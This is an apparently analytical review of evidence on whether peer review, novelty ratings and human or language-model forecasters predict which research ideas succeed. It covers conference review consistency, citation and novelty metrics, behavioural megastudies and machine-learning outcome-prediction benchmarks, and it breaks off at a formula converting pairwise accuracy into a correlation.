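Conferences score finished papers rather than proposals. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

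In both years, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best work. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Area chairs also considered how widely a paper would appeal, so these choices may be more subjective than ordinary acceptance decisions.

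More recent evidence supports this. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of three-reviewer committees using ICLR data and found almost exactly the same level of disagreement that NeurIPS measured in 2021. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that about 30% of decisions at ICLR 2026 would change if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a paper's overall rating by one level.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the reviewers' shared view of the paper's quality, the individual reviewer's own view of the paper, and that reviewer's harshness or leniency. The first two varied about equally, so roughly half of the variation in scores, leaving aside harshness and leniency, was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

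This estimate may be too optimistic. If a single score had a reliability of 0.5, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should correlate at 0.75, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The observed correlation was 0.55, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.29 for one reviewer. Discussion within each committee may account for the difference.

### Conference scores and citations

Seven years after the first experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores of all the papers submitted in 2014 with their citations. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, made similar comparisons for accepted papers from later conferences. Both teams used the logarithm of citations, so that a few famous papers would not dominate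 the result:

| Papers | Score | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted, NeurIPS 2014 | Quality | 0.05 |
| 680 rejected, NeurIPS 2014 | Quality | 0.22 |
| 4,920 accepted, ICLR 2018–2023 | Overall | 0.15 |
| 7,801 accepted, NeurIPS 2021–2023 | Overall | 0.09 to 0.10, depending on the year |

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Part of this difference arises because scores vary less among accepted papers. We calculate that this range restriction alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, only about two standard errors lower. Reviewers also missed some very influential work. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

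Acceptance attracts readers, so accepted papers may be cited more than rejected ones even if they are no better. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) found that scores and citations were related across all submissions to ICLR 2020, but that most of the trend came from the extra attention accepted papers received. Comparisons of funded and unfunded grant proposals have the same problem, because the funding itself affects the results.

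Reviewers may be better at picking out a few of the most cited papers than these correlations suggest. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) looked at 126 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The ten papers with the highest human scores included five of the 13 most cited, compared with about one expected by chance. However, this result rests on only five papers and less than two years of citations.

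The result is different when success is measured by something closer to originality. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) used the citation network to estimate the disruptiveness of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, meaning how far each paper changed the direction of later research. The correlation between disruptiveness and average review score was −0.003, and the 8,586 accepted papers were on average no more disruptive than the 13,716 rejected ones. Reviewers therefore seem able to predict to some extent how much attention a paper will get, but not whether it will change the field, at least by this measure.

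Disagreement between reviewers could be a better sign of an unusual idea than a high average score. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that highly cited papers at ICLR from 2017 to 2019 tended to have more divided scores, and suggested that one reviewer may find an idea novel while another finds it unrealistic. But *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* found no relationship between divided scores and disruptiveness.

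### Separate scores for originality

One score in the 2014 data is close to a novelty rating. NeurIPS asked reviewers to identify papers that were "very different, original, or otherwise potentially impactful", separately from their quality. Reviewers marked each paper either as different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact or as incremental. Among accepted papers, this score had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, compared with 0.05 for the quality score.

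The score was also very noisy, with a correlation of only 0.27 between the two committees. The actual scores had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, so they accounted for less than 3% of the variation. Dividing 0.16 by the square root of 0.27 gives about 0.31, a rough estimate of the correlation an ideal panel's scores would have had with the same citations.

This is some of the best evidence that judgements of originality can predict a later outcome, but reviewers were asked about impact as well as originality, so they may have been predicting citations directly. They had also read the finished paper, including its results. Their confidence in their own review had a correlation of 0.25 with citations, higher than either score, perhaps because clear papers are easier to review and easier to use.

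ICLR collected more explicit novelty scores in 2022 and 2023, when its reviewers rated technical and empirical novelty separately. Hoepner and colleagues included these reviews in their dataset but correlated citations only with the overall score. By 2026, ICLR's reviewers were scoring presentation, soundness and contribution, with no separate score for novelty.

Even the explicit novelty scores are hard to separate from general quality. The form asked about "novelty and significance" together, and the scores closely matched acceptance decisions. Liu and Zhai also tested an automated judge that reads a paper's title and abstract alongside summaries of related work. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with reviewers' scores for technical novelty, and 0.68 when they replaced the summaries with those of a random other paper. The judge matched the reviewers about as well without the relevant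 earlier work, so it was probably responding to how good the paper looked. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared.

A simple correlation between ICLR's novelty scores and citations would therefore mostly repeat the comparison for overall scores. A more informative analysis would compare accepted papers with similar ratings for correctness but different ratings for novelty. But it would still test reviewers' opinions of finished work, since the authors had already executed every idea and chosen which results to submit.

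## Whether novel work succeeds less often but wins bigger

Most of the correlations so far describe average results, so they could miss the value of novel ideas if such ideas fail more often but also produce more very large successes.

Suppose that conventional ideas gain 3 percentage points over a baseline on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Novel ideas gain only 2 points on average, but with a standard deviation of 4. If both sets of gains follow bell curves, the two portfolios compare like this:

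| | Conventional ideas | Novel ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any gain | 93% | 69% |
| Chance of a gain above 10 points | 0.02% | 2.3% |
| Average gain | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected best of 2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Expected best of 10 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Expected best of 100 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

A team that can build only one idea can expect a larger gain from a conventional one, but with two attempts, the better of two novel ideas has a slightly higher expected gain than the better of two conventional ones. In a pool with equal numbers of each, novelty would correlate at about −0.16 with the gain, even though novel ideas would produce nearly all the gains above 10 points.

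The 43-project study was too small to test this argument. If one novel idea in 100 is a large success, a sample of 43 novel ideas would contain no large successes about 65% of the time. Databases of published papers are large enough, but they seldom include reviewers' novelty ratings, so researchers have used computed novelty instead.

### How computed novelty works

Many formulas treat a new idea as an unusual combination of old ones. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, counted how often papers published in a given year cited each pair of journals together. They then shuffled the citations at random, while keeping the number that each paper gave and received, to see how often the pair would occur by chance. The pair's score is

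*z* = (actual count − average count by chance) / standard deviation of the chance counts.

In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pair, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one. A paper's median score measures how conventional it is overall, and its 10th-percentile score shows whether it also contains some unusual pairs. A paper can therefore be both conventional and novel.

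Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted only pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair adds more to a paper's novelty if the two journals have little in common:

novelty = sum of (1 − similarity) over all new pairs.

They measured the similarity of two journals by listing how often each had appeared alongside every other journal in the previous three years, then comparing the lists. In their example, one journal has appeared 3, 0 and 5 times with three others, and its new partner has appeared 6, 2 and 3 times with the same three. Their similarity is (3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) / (√34 × √49) = 0.81, so the pair adds only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

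A 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, on a microscope that slices brain tissue and photographs each new surface, scored 8.99. It cited 19 journals, which form 171 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new. Each joined *Nature Materials* to a journal in a distant field such as neuroscience, so each added almost a full point to the score.

The same approach works for keywords. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) had a librarian assign standard medical keywords to grant proposals. A proposal's novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 22 million published articles. A proposal with twelve keywords has 66 pairs, so if ten of them were new, it would score 10/66, or about 0.15.

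Other formulas measure how much a text differs from earlier ones. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (Zhuang and Acuna, 2019) reduced each grant's summary to a mixture of 50 topics. A program learned which mixtures were typical of grants from the previous two years, then scored each new grant from 0 to 1 by how far its mixture fell outside them.

### Large successes and failures among novel papers

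Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers and calculated how many became hits, which they defined as the 5% with the most citations after eight years. These are the hit rates for papers from the 1990s:

| | Some unusual pairs | Few or no unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers with unusual pairs of sources had about 3.3 more hits per 100 than papers without them, whether or not the rest of the paper was conventional. But conventional papers had about 3.8 more hits per 100 than less conventional ones, so familiarity mattered at least as much as novelty. The most successful type of paper, which made up only 6.7% of the total, added a few unusual pairs to otherwise familiar sources. Reviewers who give the highest ratings to ideas that depart from existing work in every respect might overlook such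 papers.

Hit rates don't include failures. Wang and colleagues measured both ends of the range in 773,311 articles from 2001, using 14 years of citations. Of these articles, 89% contained no new journal pairs. The researchers called the top 1% in each field highly novel and compared them with articles that had no new pairs, after adjusting for field, number of references and authorship:

| Outcome | Highly novel articles |
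|---|---|
| Average citations | 12% more |
| Dispersion of citations | 15% higher |
| Odds of reaching the top 1% | 40% higher |
| Odds of reaching the top 10% instead of the middle 80% | 17% higher |
| Odds of falling in the bottom 10% instead of the middle 80% | 17% higher |

Highly novel articles were modestly more common at both the top and the bottom, as the argument predicts. If 10 in every 1,000 ordinary articles reach the top 1%, about 14 in every 1,000 highly novel ones do. If 100 in every 1,000 ordinary articles fall in the bottom tenth, about 113 in every 1,000 highly novel ones do. Highly novel articles also did better on average, so in these data novelty brought more risk without reducing average success.

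The real risk is probably greater, because projects that fail too badly to be published never enter the data. An earlier study of patents by Lee Fleming fits the argument better. As Boudreau and colleagues describe it, novel combinations of technologies did worse on average, but their results varied more and they led to more breakthroughs.

Novel work also took longer to succeed. In Wang and colleagues' data, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first two years, and became more likely only from the fourth year. Denk and Horstmann's paper took until 2012 to reach the top 1% in biology. In a study that counts only two years of citations, novelty could easily appear not to matter. Highly novel articles also had 62% higher odds of being in the top 1% for citations from outside their own field, but no significant advantage within it.

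Zhuang and Acuna found a positive relationship between novelty and citations even when they measured novelty from the grant summary instead of the finished paper. They linked 170,000 grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), another large US funder, to 920,000 publications. They estimate that papers from the most novel grants receive 76 citations each at the NSF, compared with 29 for the least novel, and 56 compared with 40 at the NIH. Novel grants produced about as many papers as others, so by that measure there was no sign that they failed more often.

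But few choices are between the two ends of the scale. A difference of 0.1 in novelty went with about five more citations per paper at the NSF and fewer than two more at the NIH. The NIH result stopped being statistically significant when Zhuang and Acuna used 100 topics instead of 50, or compared each grant with three years of earlier grants instead of two. All these grants had passed review, so reviewers may already have removed the worst of the novel proposals.

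The kind of novelty seems to matter too. Shi and Evans (2023) found in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, a study of tens of millions of papers and patents, that those with unexpected combinations of keywords and cited journals were more likely to rank in the top 10% for citations. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to label 15,322 articles in *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Articles in which only the results were new received more citations, and reached the top 1% more often, than articles in which all three were new.

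### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

If novel work produces more of the largest successes, reviewers who mark it down could cause a funder to miss its best projects. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reviewed the evidence and called peer review "probably anti-innovation".

Boudreau and colleagues tested this at a US medical school that had invited short proposals for research on a hormonal disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals. Applicants and evaluators were anonymous to each other. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10. A proposal one standard deviation more novel scored about 0.24 points lower, which would move it down about seven places in the ranking of 150.

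*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, shows that most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, more novel proposals got higher scores. The random assignment of evaluators rules out the possibility that novel proposals happened to get harsher ones. Novelty itself can't be randomly assigned, but adjusting for the applicant's publications and the proposal's length and topic made little difference to the result.

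Boudreau and colleagues computed novelty from keywords, while reviewers in the 2024 ideation study rated it themselves. This difference could explain why the penalty for computed novelty seems to contradict the 2024 study, in which reviewers gave higher overall scores to ideas they considered novel. Reviewers may like an idea that strikes them as new and still mark down one whose parts they have never seen together. The penalty is therefore not evidence that a high novelty rating hurts a proposal.

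*Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) found a similar penalty for scientists whose past work was novel. It examined 255 applications to a Swiss programme that funded collaborative research to promote breakthroughs. It classed a scientist as novel if one of their recent papers was the first to cite a particular pair of journals together and at least 20 later papers cited the same pair. Applications led by novel scientists scored 0.70 points lower on a six-point scale, after adjustments. From the published percentages, we calculate that about 29% of these applications won funding, compared with 47% of the others. Unlike the medical school's evaluators, the Swiss panel knew who the applicants were, so it may have judged their records as much as their proposals.

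Journals seem to treat novelty differently. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied Uzzi and colleagues' measure to about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The journals accepted 32% of them on average. After adjustments, they accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Conventional papers had a larger advantage, of 19.9 points, and papers that were both novel and conventional generally did best.

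Most of the preference for novelty came from editors. Across the journals with available reviews, reviewers' recommendations had little relationship with novelty. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors' acceptance rate was 7 percentage points higher for the most novel papers than for the least novel, and 18 points higher at the leading biology journal *Cell*.

Missing papers could explain part of this. Teplitskiy and colleagues usually needed a published version to compute a manuscript's novelty, so they left out many rejected manuscripts, including about half of those that *Cell* rejected. If novel papers are harder to publish elsewhere after a rejection, the data would be missing more novel rejections than conventional ones, and journals would seem to favor novelty more than they do. But novelty still predicted acceptance in a smaller set of original submissions to *Cell*.

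Reviewers' attitude to risk may help explain why proposals and papers fare differently. Gallo and Schmaling, in *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, asked 605 experienced reviewers to score an imaginary proposal from another reviewer's comments on it. Every participant scored a low-risk version and one of three riskier versions:

| Added risk | Odds of a worse score multiplied by |
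|---|---|
| The lead scientist has little experience of running research | 15.0 |
| The team has done no pilot studies | 21.7 |
| Both | 36.2 |

These estimates are imprecise, and the true figure for pilot studies could be anywhere from 5.5 to 85. But the effect is clearly large, and *Peer review* (2022) reports that risks predicted the scores better than strengths did. Although the experiment didn't vary novelty, it suggests how novelty could lower a score indirectly, since a team with a very new idea is less likely to have pilot results.

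### Bias or a correct discount

A low score for a novel proposal reflects bias only if the proposal deserves a higher one. Boudreau and colleagues favour bias as the explanation, arguing that experts misjudge ideas that lie beyond what they know. They found that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the reduction in scores. But they had no outcomes to compare with the scores, and they acknowledge that novel proposals may have lower expected results.

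They also point out that scores should vary more for novel proposals if their true quality varies more, but they did not. This is weak evidence of bias, because an evaluator who can't tell which novel ideas will succeed might sensibly give them all similar, fairly low scores, even if their results later differ widely.

A better test would compare the results of novel and conventional proposals that had received the same score. Reviewers marked novelty down too far if the novel proposals did better, and by the right amount if both kinds did equally well. Teplitskiy and colleagues provide only weak evidence on this, because they compared novelty with citations but not among papers with equal scores. Manuscripts that were more novel had slightly more citations after one year. In the smaller set with five years of citations, they had fewer, though the result depended on which adjustments the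 researchers made.

Whether reviewers are right to discount novel ideas also depends on what the funder wants. In the two portfolios above, a reviewer who predicted average gains perfectly would score conventional ideas at 3 and novel ideas at 2. Those scores would be good advice for someone with one attempt but bad advice for someone with ten. Wang and colleagues also found that the large successes of novel papers came from citations in other fields, so reviewers could be right about the value of novel ideas to their own field and wrong about their value to science as a whole.

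Reviewers who value surprising discoveries might still mark down novel proposals but not novel papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which an idea can change reviewers' minds only if they doubt it at first. Researchers can overcome that doubt with results in a paper, but they have none yet when they write a proposal. If this is right, the medical school's evaluators and the journals' reviewers could have had the same attitude to novelty but seen different evidence.

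Researchers, as well as reviewers, may keep risky ideas from being tested. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* presents a model in which other scientists can't observe how risky a project was or how hard the researchers worked on it, so they can't reward people for taking a good risk that failed. Researchers therefore choose safer projects. The novel projects in a funder's records may therefore be an unusual group, proposed by people who were especially confident or had little to lose by failing.

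### Surprise and replication

Citations can't show whether a surprising finding is true. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published replications of 100 experiments from three psychology journals. A statistically significant effect appeared in 97% of the original experiments but only 36% of the replications. More surprising findings replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24.

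The correlation of −0.24 means that a finding one standard deviation more surprising was about 12 percentage points less likely to replicate. With about 100 experiments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.42 to −0.05, so the link is probably real but could be very weak. This is only indirect evidence about novelty ratings, because the ratings described findings that were already published, and a novel method can produce an unsurprising result.

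Surprising claims should replicate less often even if the researchers who make them are just as careful, because such claims are less likely to be true in the first place. Suppose that half of all conventional ideas work and only one in ten novel ideas does. An experiment detects 80% of the ideas that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. For 100 ideas of each kind, the expected results are:

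| | Conventional ideas | Novel ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Working ideas that pass | 40 | 8 |
| Failing ideas that pass | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Share of passes that are false | 6% | 36% |

This is a problem for anyone who tries many novel ideas and keeps the best, because the idea that looks best may not actually work. Repeating the experiments greatly reduces this risk. If the 12 or 13 novel ideas that passed were tested again independently, about 6.4 working ideas and 0.2 failing ones would pass again, so only about 3% of the remaining successes would be false. A funder who wants rare large successes should therefore set aside money to repeat the most promising experiments.

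### Testing whether ratings find the large successes

The citation studies above all used formulas to measure novelty, so they can't show that a reviewer who gives an idea an 8 for novelty has spotted a potential breakthrough. To test that, researchers would have to collect ratings before execution and then execute ideas from the whole range of ratings. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as a large success, such as a gain above a certain size that a second team can reproduce. They would then compare the average result and the share of large successes at each rating.

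The ratings would also have to add information that other measures don't already provide. If they predicted large successes only as well as a keyword formula did, the formula would take less work. If reviewers' excitement or their forecasts of effectiveness predicted the same successes, there would be no reason to credit novelty. The test should therefore compare ideas that have similar computed novelty and similar scores for other qualities, but different novelty ratings.

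Such a study would have to be large. If 5% of low-rated ideas and 10% of high-rated ones were large successes, researchers would need about 435 ideas in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Executing all of them would take about 90,000 hours at 103 hours per idea, the average in the 43-project study. If the ratings were only as informative as Wang and colleagues' formula, with successes in 1% of one group and 1.4% of the other, the study would need about 11,600 ideas in each group.

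The NIH could start more cheaply with its own records, because papers from the first grants with separate innovation scores have had years to collect citations. Analysts could compare grants with similar scores for approach and significance, and check whether those with better innovation scores led to more of the most cited papers and also included more projects with few or no citations. If both were true, that would support the view that reviewers can recognise high-risk, high-reward research. However, the records would not include results for any applications that reviewers considered innovative but too risky to fund.

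## Predicting directly which idea will work

Novelty ratings may fail to predict success because novelty is the wrong thing to ask about, or because nobody can foresee which ideas will work. Asking people to predict results directly helps separate these explanations. In the 43-project study, reviewers' forecasts of effectiveness did little better than their novelty ratings, but the panels were small and the outcomes were other reviewers' opinions. Other researchers have compared forecasts with measured results, often with many more forecasters or ideas.

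### Forecasts of behavioural experiments

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) reports the best-known test. Participants scored points by alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. The experiment compared 18 incentives, such as payment per point, delayed payment or comparison with other people. Academic economists saw the results for three incentives and predicted the other 15. Their average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. An economist's citations, academic rank and field were unrelated to accuracy. Experts as a group made smaller errors than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives, which is what someone choosing among ideas needs to do.

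Much of this success may have come from the easy part of the problem. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, drew straight lines between the three results the economists had seen, as if participants cared only about their expected pay. This model's errors were no larger than the economists'. The economists tended to overestimate psychological effects. For example, they expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25.

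Bowen found the same optimism in other experiments:

| What forecasters predicted | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits from 53 exercise programmes | 90 practitioners | 2.5 a week | One every six weeks |
| Effect of 126 trials by US "nudge units", which test small changes to public services | 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
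| Chance that a published psychology finding would replicate | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

In the first two cases, predicting that nothing would have any effect gave smaller squared errors than the experts' forecasts. But that prediction gives every idea the same score, so it can't help anyone choose between them, while over-optimistic experts may still rank the ideas correctly. The replication forecasts are more worrying, because the psychologists' probabilities had larger squared errors than predicting 50% for every study.

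The broadest evidence on ranking is more encouraging and comes from *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast for a treatment was "quite predictive" of its actual effect. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, only reviewers who knew the subject gave scores that predicted results. Judging a biomedical proposal may take more specialist knowledge than judging an intervention such as a text message or a payment scheme.

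### Megastudies

A megastudy tests many treatments at the same time, on the same population and with the same measure of success, so it is a good way to find out whether people can pick the best of many ideas. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared programmes for increasing gym visits and found that 45% of them raised weekly visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people small rewards for returning after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would be most effective.

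However, this was a weak test of the judges. According to *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022), each judge saw only three programmes, and each programme received 17 forecasts from laypeople, nine from public health academics and five from practitioners. The programmes also had similar effects. Only 13 of the 53 differed significantly from any other, although the study had more than 61,000 participants. With so much noise in both the forecasts and the results, even a fairly strong true correlation could have gone undetected.

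A later megastudy tested 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination on nearly 700,000 pharmacy customers, and forecasters predicted the results of all 22. Collins reports that laypeople's forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the actual vaccination rates, while the forecasts of scientists who had contributed messages did not correlate with them. With 22 messages, the 95% interval for the laypeople's correlation runs from about 0.24 to 0.82. Neither group foresaw the most successful message, which told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you".

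Range restriction may have made the scientists' forecasts less accurate. Duckworth and Milkman (2022) explain in *A guide to megastudies* that the organisers received more than 30 designs and chose nine, partly by forecasting their impact. If the organisers had already removed the designs that looked weak to a behavioural scientist, the remaining designs would have differed less in the qualities other behavioural scientists use to judge them. This doesn't explain why laypeople did well with the same messages.

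Sometimes experts and laypeople make the same mistake. In a megastudy of COVID-19 booster vaccinations, some patients received reminders and an offer of a free return ride to the pharmacy. *A megastudy to increase vaccination at scale* reports that both groups predicted the rides would do better than reminders alone, but adding the rides made no difference. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports that the lay forecasters had reviewed nine sets of messages and knew the vaccination rate without any message, so they had a reasonable basis for comparison. Averaging more forecasts would not have corrected this shared error.

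### Choosing the better of two machine-learning ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well forecasters can predict which of two machine-learning ideas will work better. The forecaster reads a research goal, the benchmarks (standard tests) that will measure it, and descriptions of two methods, then predicts which method will win on more of the benchmarks. The team took the methods and results from conference papers. They paired only methods compared in the same paper, so that both were tested under the same conditions, and removed ties. This produced 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 for training.

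Human experts did no better than chance. The team recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 of the pairs. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgement, and the majority in each group was right 48.9% of the time. Individual researchers agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time. This is weak evidence of a shared view of what works, because we calculate that five people guessing at random would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

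Wen and colleagues' own system did better. They trained the language model GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 earlier pairs and added a program that searched for related papers. The system chose correctly in 77% of all the test pairs and in 64.4% of the 45 that the researchers judged. It got seven more of those 45 right than the researchers did, a difference that could be luck.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, and got credit only if both answers were correct, so independent random guesses would score 25%. Wen and colleagues call the models' results no better than random guessing, but a score of 52% could come either from a model that guessed at random and then picked the same idea in both orders, or from one that could often identify the better idea but was easily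 swayed by the order.

The most relevant test for newly proposed ideas used 35 ideas from Si and colleagues' research that experts had executed but not yet published. Wen and colleagues compared each idea with its baseline and removed two ties. The system correctly predicted 21 of the remaining 33 results (63.6%, with an interval from about 47% to 80%). Many of the projects in Si and colleagues' study barely improved on their baselines, so always choosing the baseline might also have worked well. We can't tell whether the system beat that rule without knowing how often the baseline won. The descriptions of the ideas came from the finished papers, so they may have included details that the original proposals lacked.

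### Leakage and shortcuts

A model may seem to predict a result that was already in its training data or search results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues used only test pairs in which at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and limited the search program to earlier papers.

A forecaster could also do well by always choosing the newer idea, because authors seldom publish a method that loses to its baselines. But the system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas also had little effect.

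The team also had a language model suggest other features that the system might favour, and tested 289 of them. One was a focus on novel conceptual frameworks. The system was right 81.6% of the time when the winning idea had more of this focus than the losing one, and 61.2% of the time when it did not. The system may therefore have favoured ideas that sounded novel, although it was less sensitive to whether an idea was entirely new or an incremental change.

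### Smaller models and easy pairs

Predicting outcomes doesn't seem to require a very large model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained models with 8 billion parameters on most of a set of 11,488 pairs of ideas collected from public leaderboards. The best model chose the winner in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The study used the same strict rule about order, so random guessing would again score 25%.

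The results depend heavily on the type of pair:

| Test pairs | Trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, results about 1 standard deviation apart | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| Language tasks, about 2 standard deviations apart | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| Language tasks, about 3 standard deviations apart | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| Other fields, any gap | 45.7% | 46.0% |

For the language tasks, Mule and colleagues left out pairs whose results were less than 0.8 standard deviations apart. If results follow a bell curve, about 43% of randomly chosen pairs are closer than that. The 77.1% was therefore measured without the hardest pairs, and someone choosing among several promising ideas will mostly face hard pairs.

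The trained model's advantage also disappeared in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Its language test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years as its training pairs, though not from the same ideas. It may therefore have learned which types of method tend to win on those leaderboards. That is useful but might not apply to a new problem. One version was trained to explain its choices, and its explanations sometimes included the claim that an idea was better because it was more recent, even though the descriptions gave no dates.

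Wen and colleagues' test set provides better evidence of transfer. Another version of the model scored 67.5% on it, well above GPT-4.1 without training but below the 77% that Wen and colleagues' own system scored.

### Predicting the size of the gain

Predicting which idea will win doesn't show by how much. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five current models to predict actual scores. Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight past machine-learning competitions, then implemented them and measured the results. For example, one program identified who wrote a text. Adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions cut the program's error from 0.432 to 0.361.

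The forecasting models saw the current program and its score, the idea, and the exact changes to the code. After removing 19 ideas with failed runs or missing predictions, the team had these results:

| Model | Share of variation explained | Equivalent correlation | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% |
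| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% |

These correlations are far stronger than any that reviewers achieved in the 43-project study. One reason may be that the outcomes were less noisy. When two different models implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other for 58 of the ideas, so the choice of model made little difference. The forecasters also had the finished code, which a reviewer of a proposal does not, and the three strongest models did worse without it.

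The design also made prediction easier. Bansal and colleagues told the models to make half of the ideas worsen the score, in order to get a wide range of outcomes. These bad ideas had to be plausible, but a real research system tries to propose only good ones. The wider range raises the correlation, the reverse of range restriction. If the results of ideas meant to help varied only 60% as much as those of the whole set, a correlation of 0.70 would fall to about 0.51.

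Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation in a task on detecting abusive comments but 39% in one on identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% to 2%. The competitions are public, so the models may have been trained on accounts of what worked in some of them, although the experiments were new. All five models underestimated large changes, unlike the human forecasters who overestimated the effects of behavioural treatments. For a team hoping for a rare large success, an idea may therefore still be worth trying even if a model predicts a modest gain.

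### Knowing when a result is predictable

Forecasts in the natural sciences have been much less accurate. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. To limit leakage, all the experiments came from papers published after March 2025. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. These figures are not comparable with the accuracy of a choice between two ideas, because many questions required a number or a written explanation.

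The experts were better than the models at identifying which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better at identifying which results they can predict.

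Experts were right on only 20% of questions overall, so the most predictable group, where they were right 80% of the time, must be a minority. It contains at most a fifth of the questions if experts were right at least 5% of the time on the rest. A funder could still benefit by asking reviewers whether an outcome is predictable, relying on their forecast when they say yes, and running a cheap pilot experiment when they say no.

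Asking forecasters how confident they feel may not work as well. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. Perhaps people are better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at judging their own skill, but the studies also differ in subject and method.

### From two ideas to hundreds

A research group seldom has just two ideas. If a forecaster has the same accuracy on every kind of random pair, and both forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, we can convert that accuracy into a correlation:

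accuracy = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

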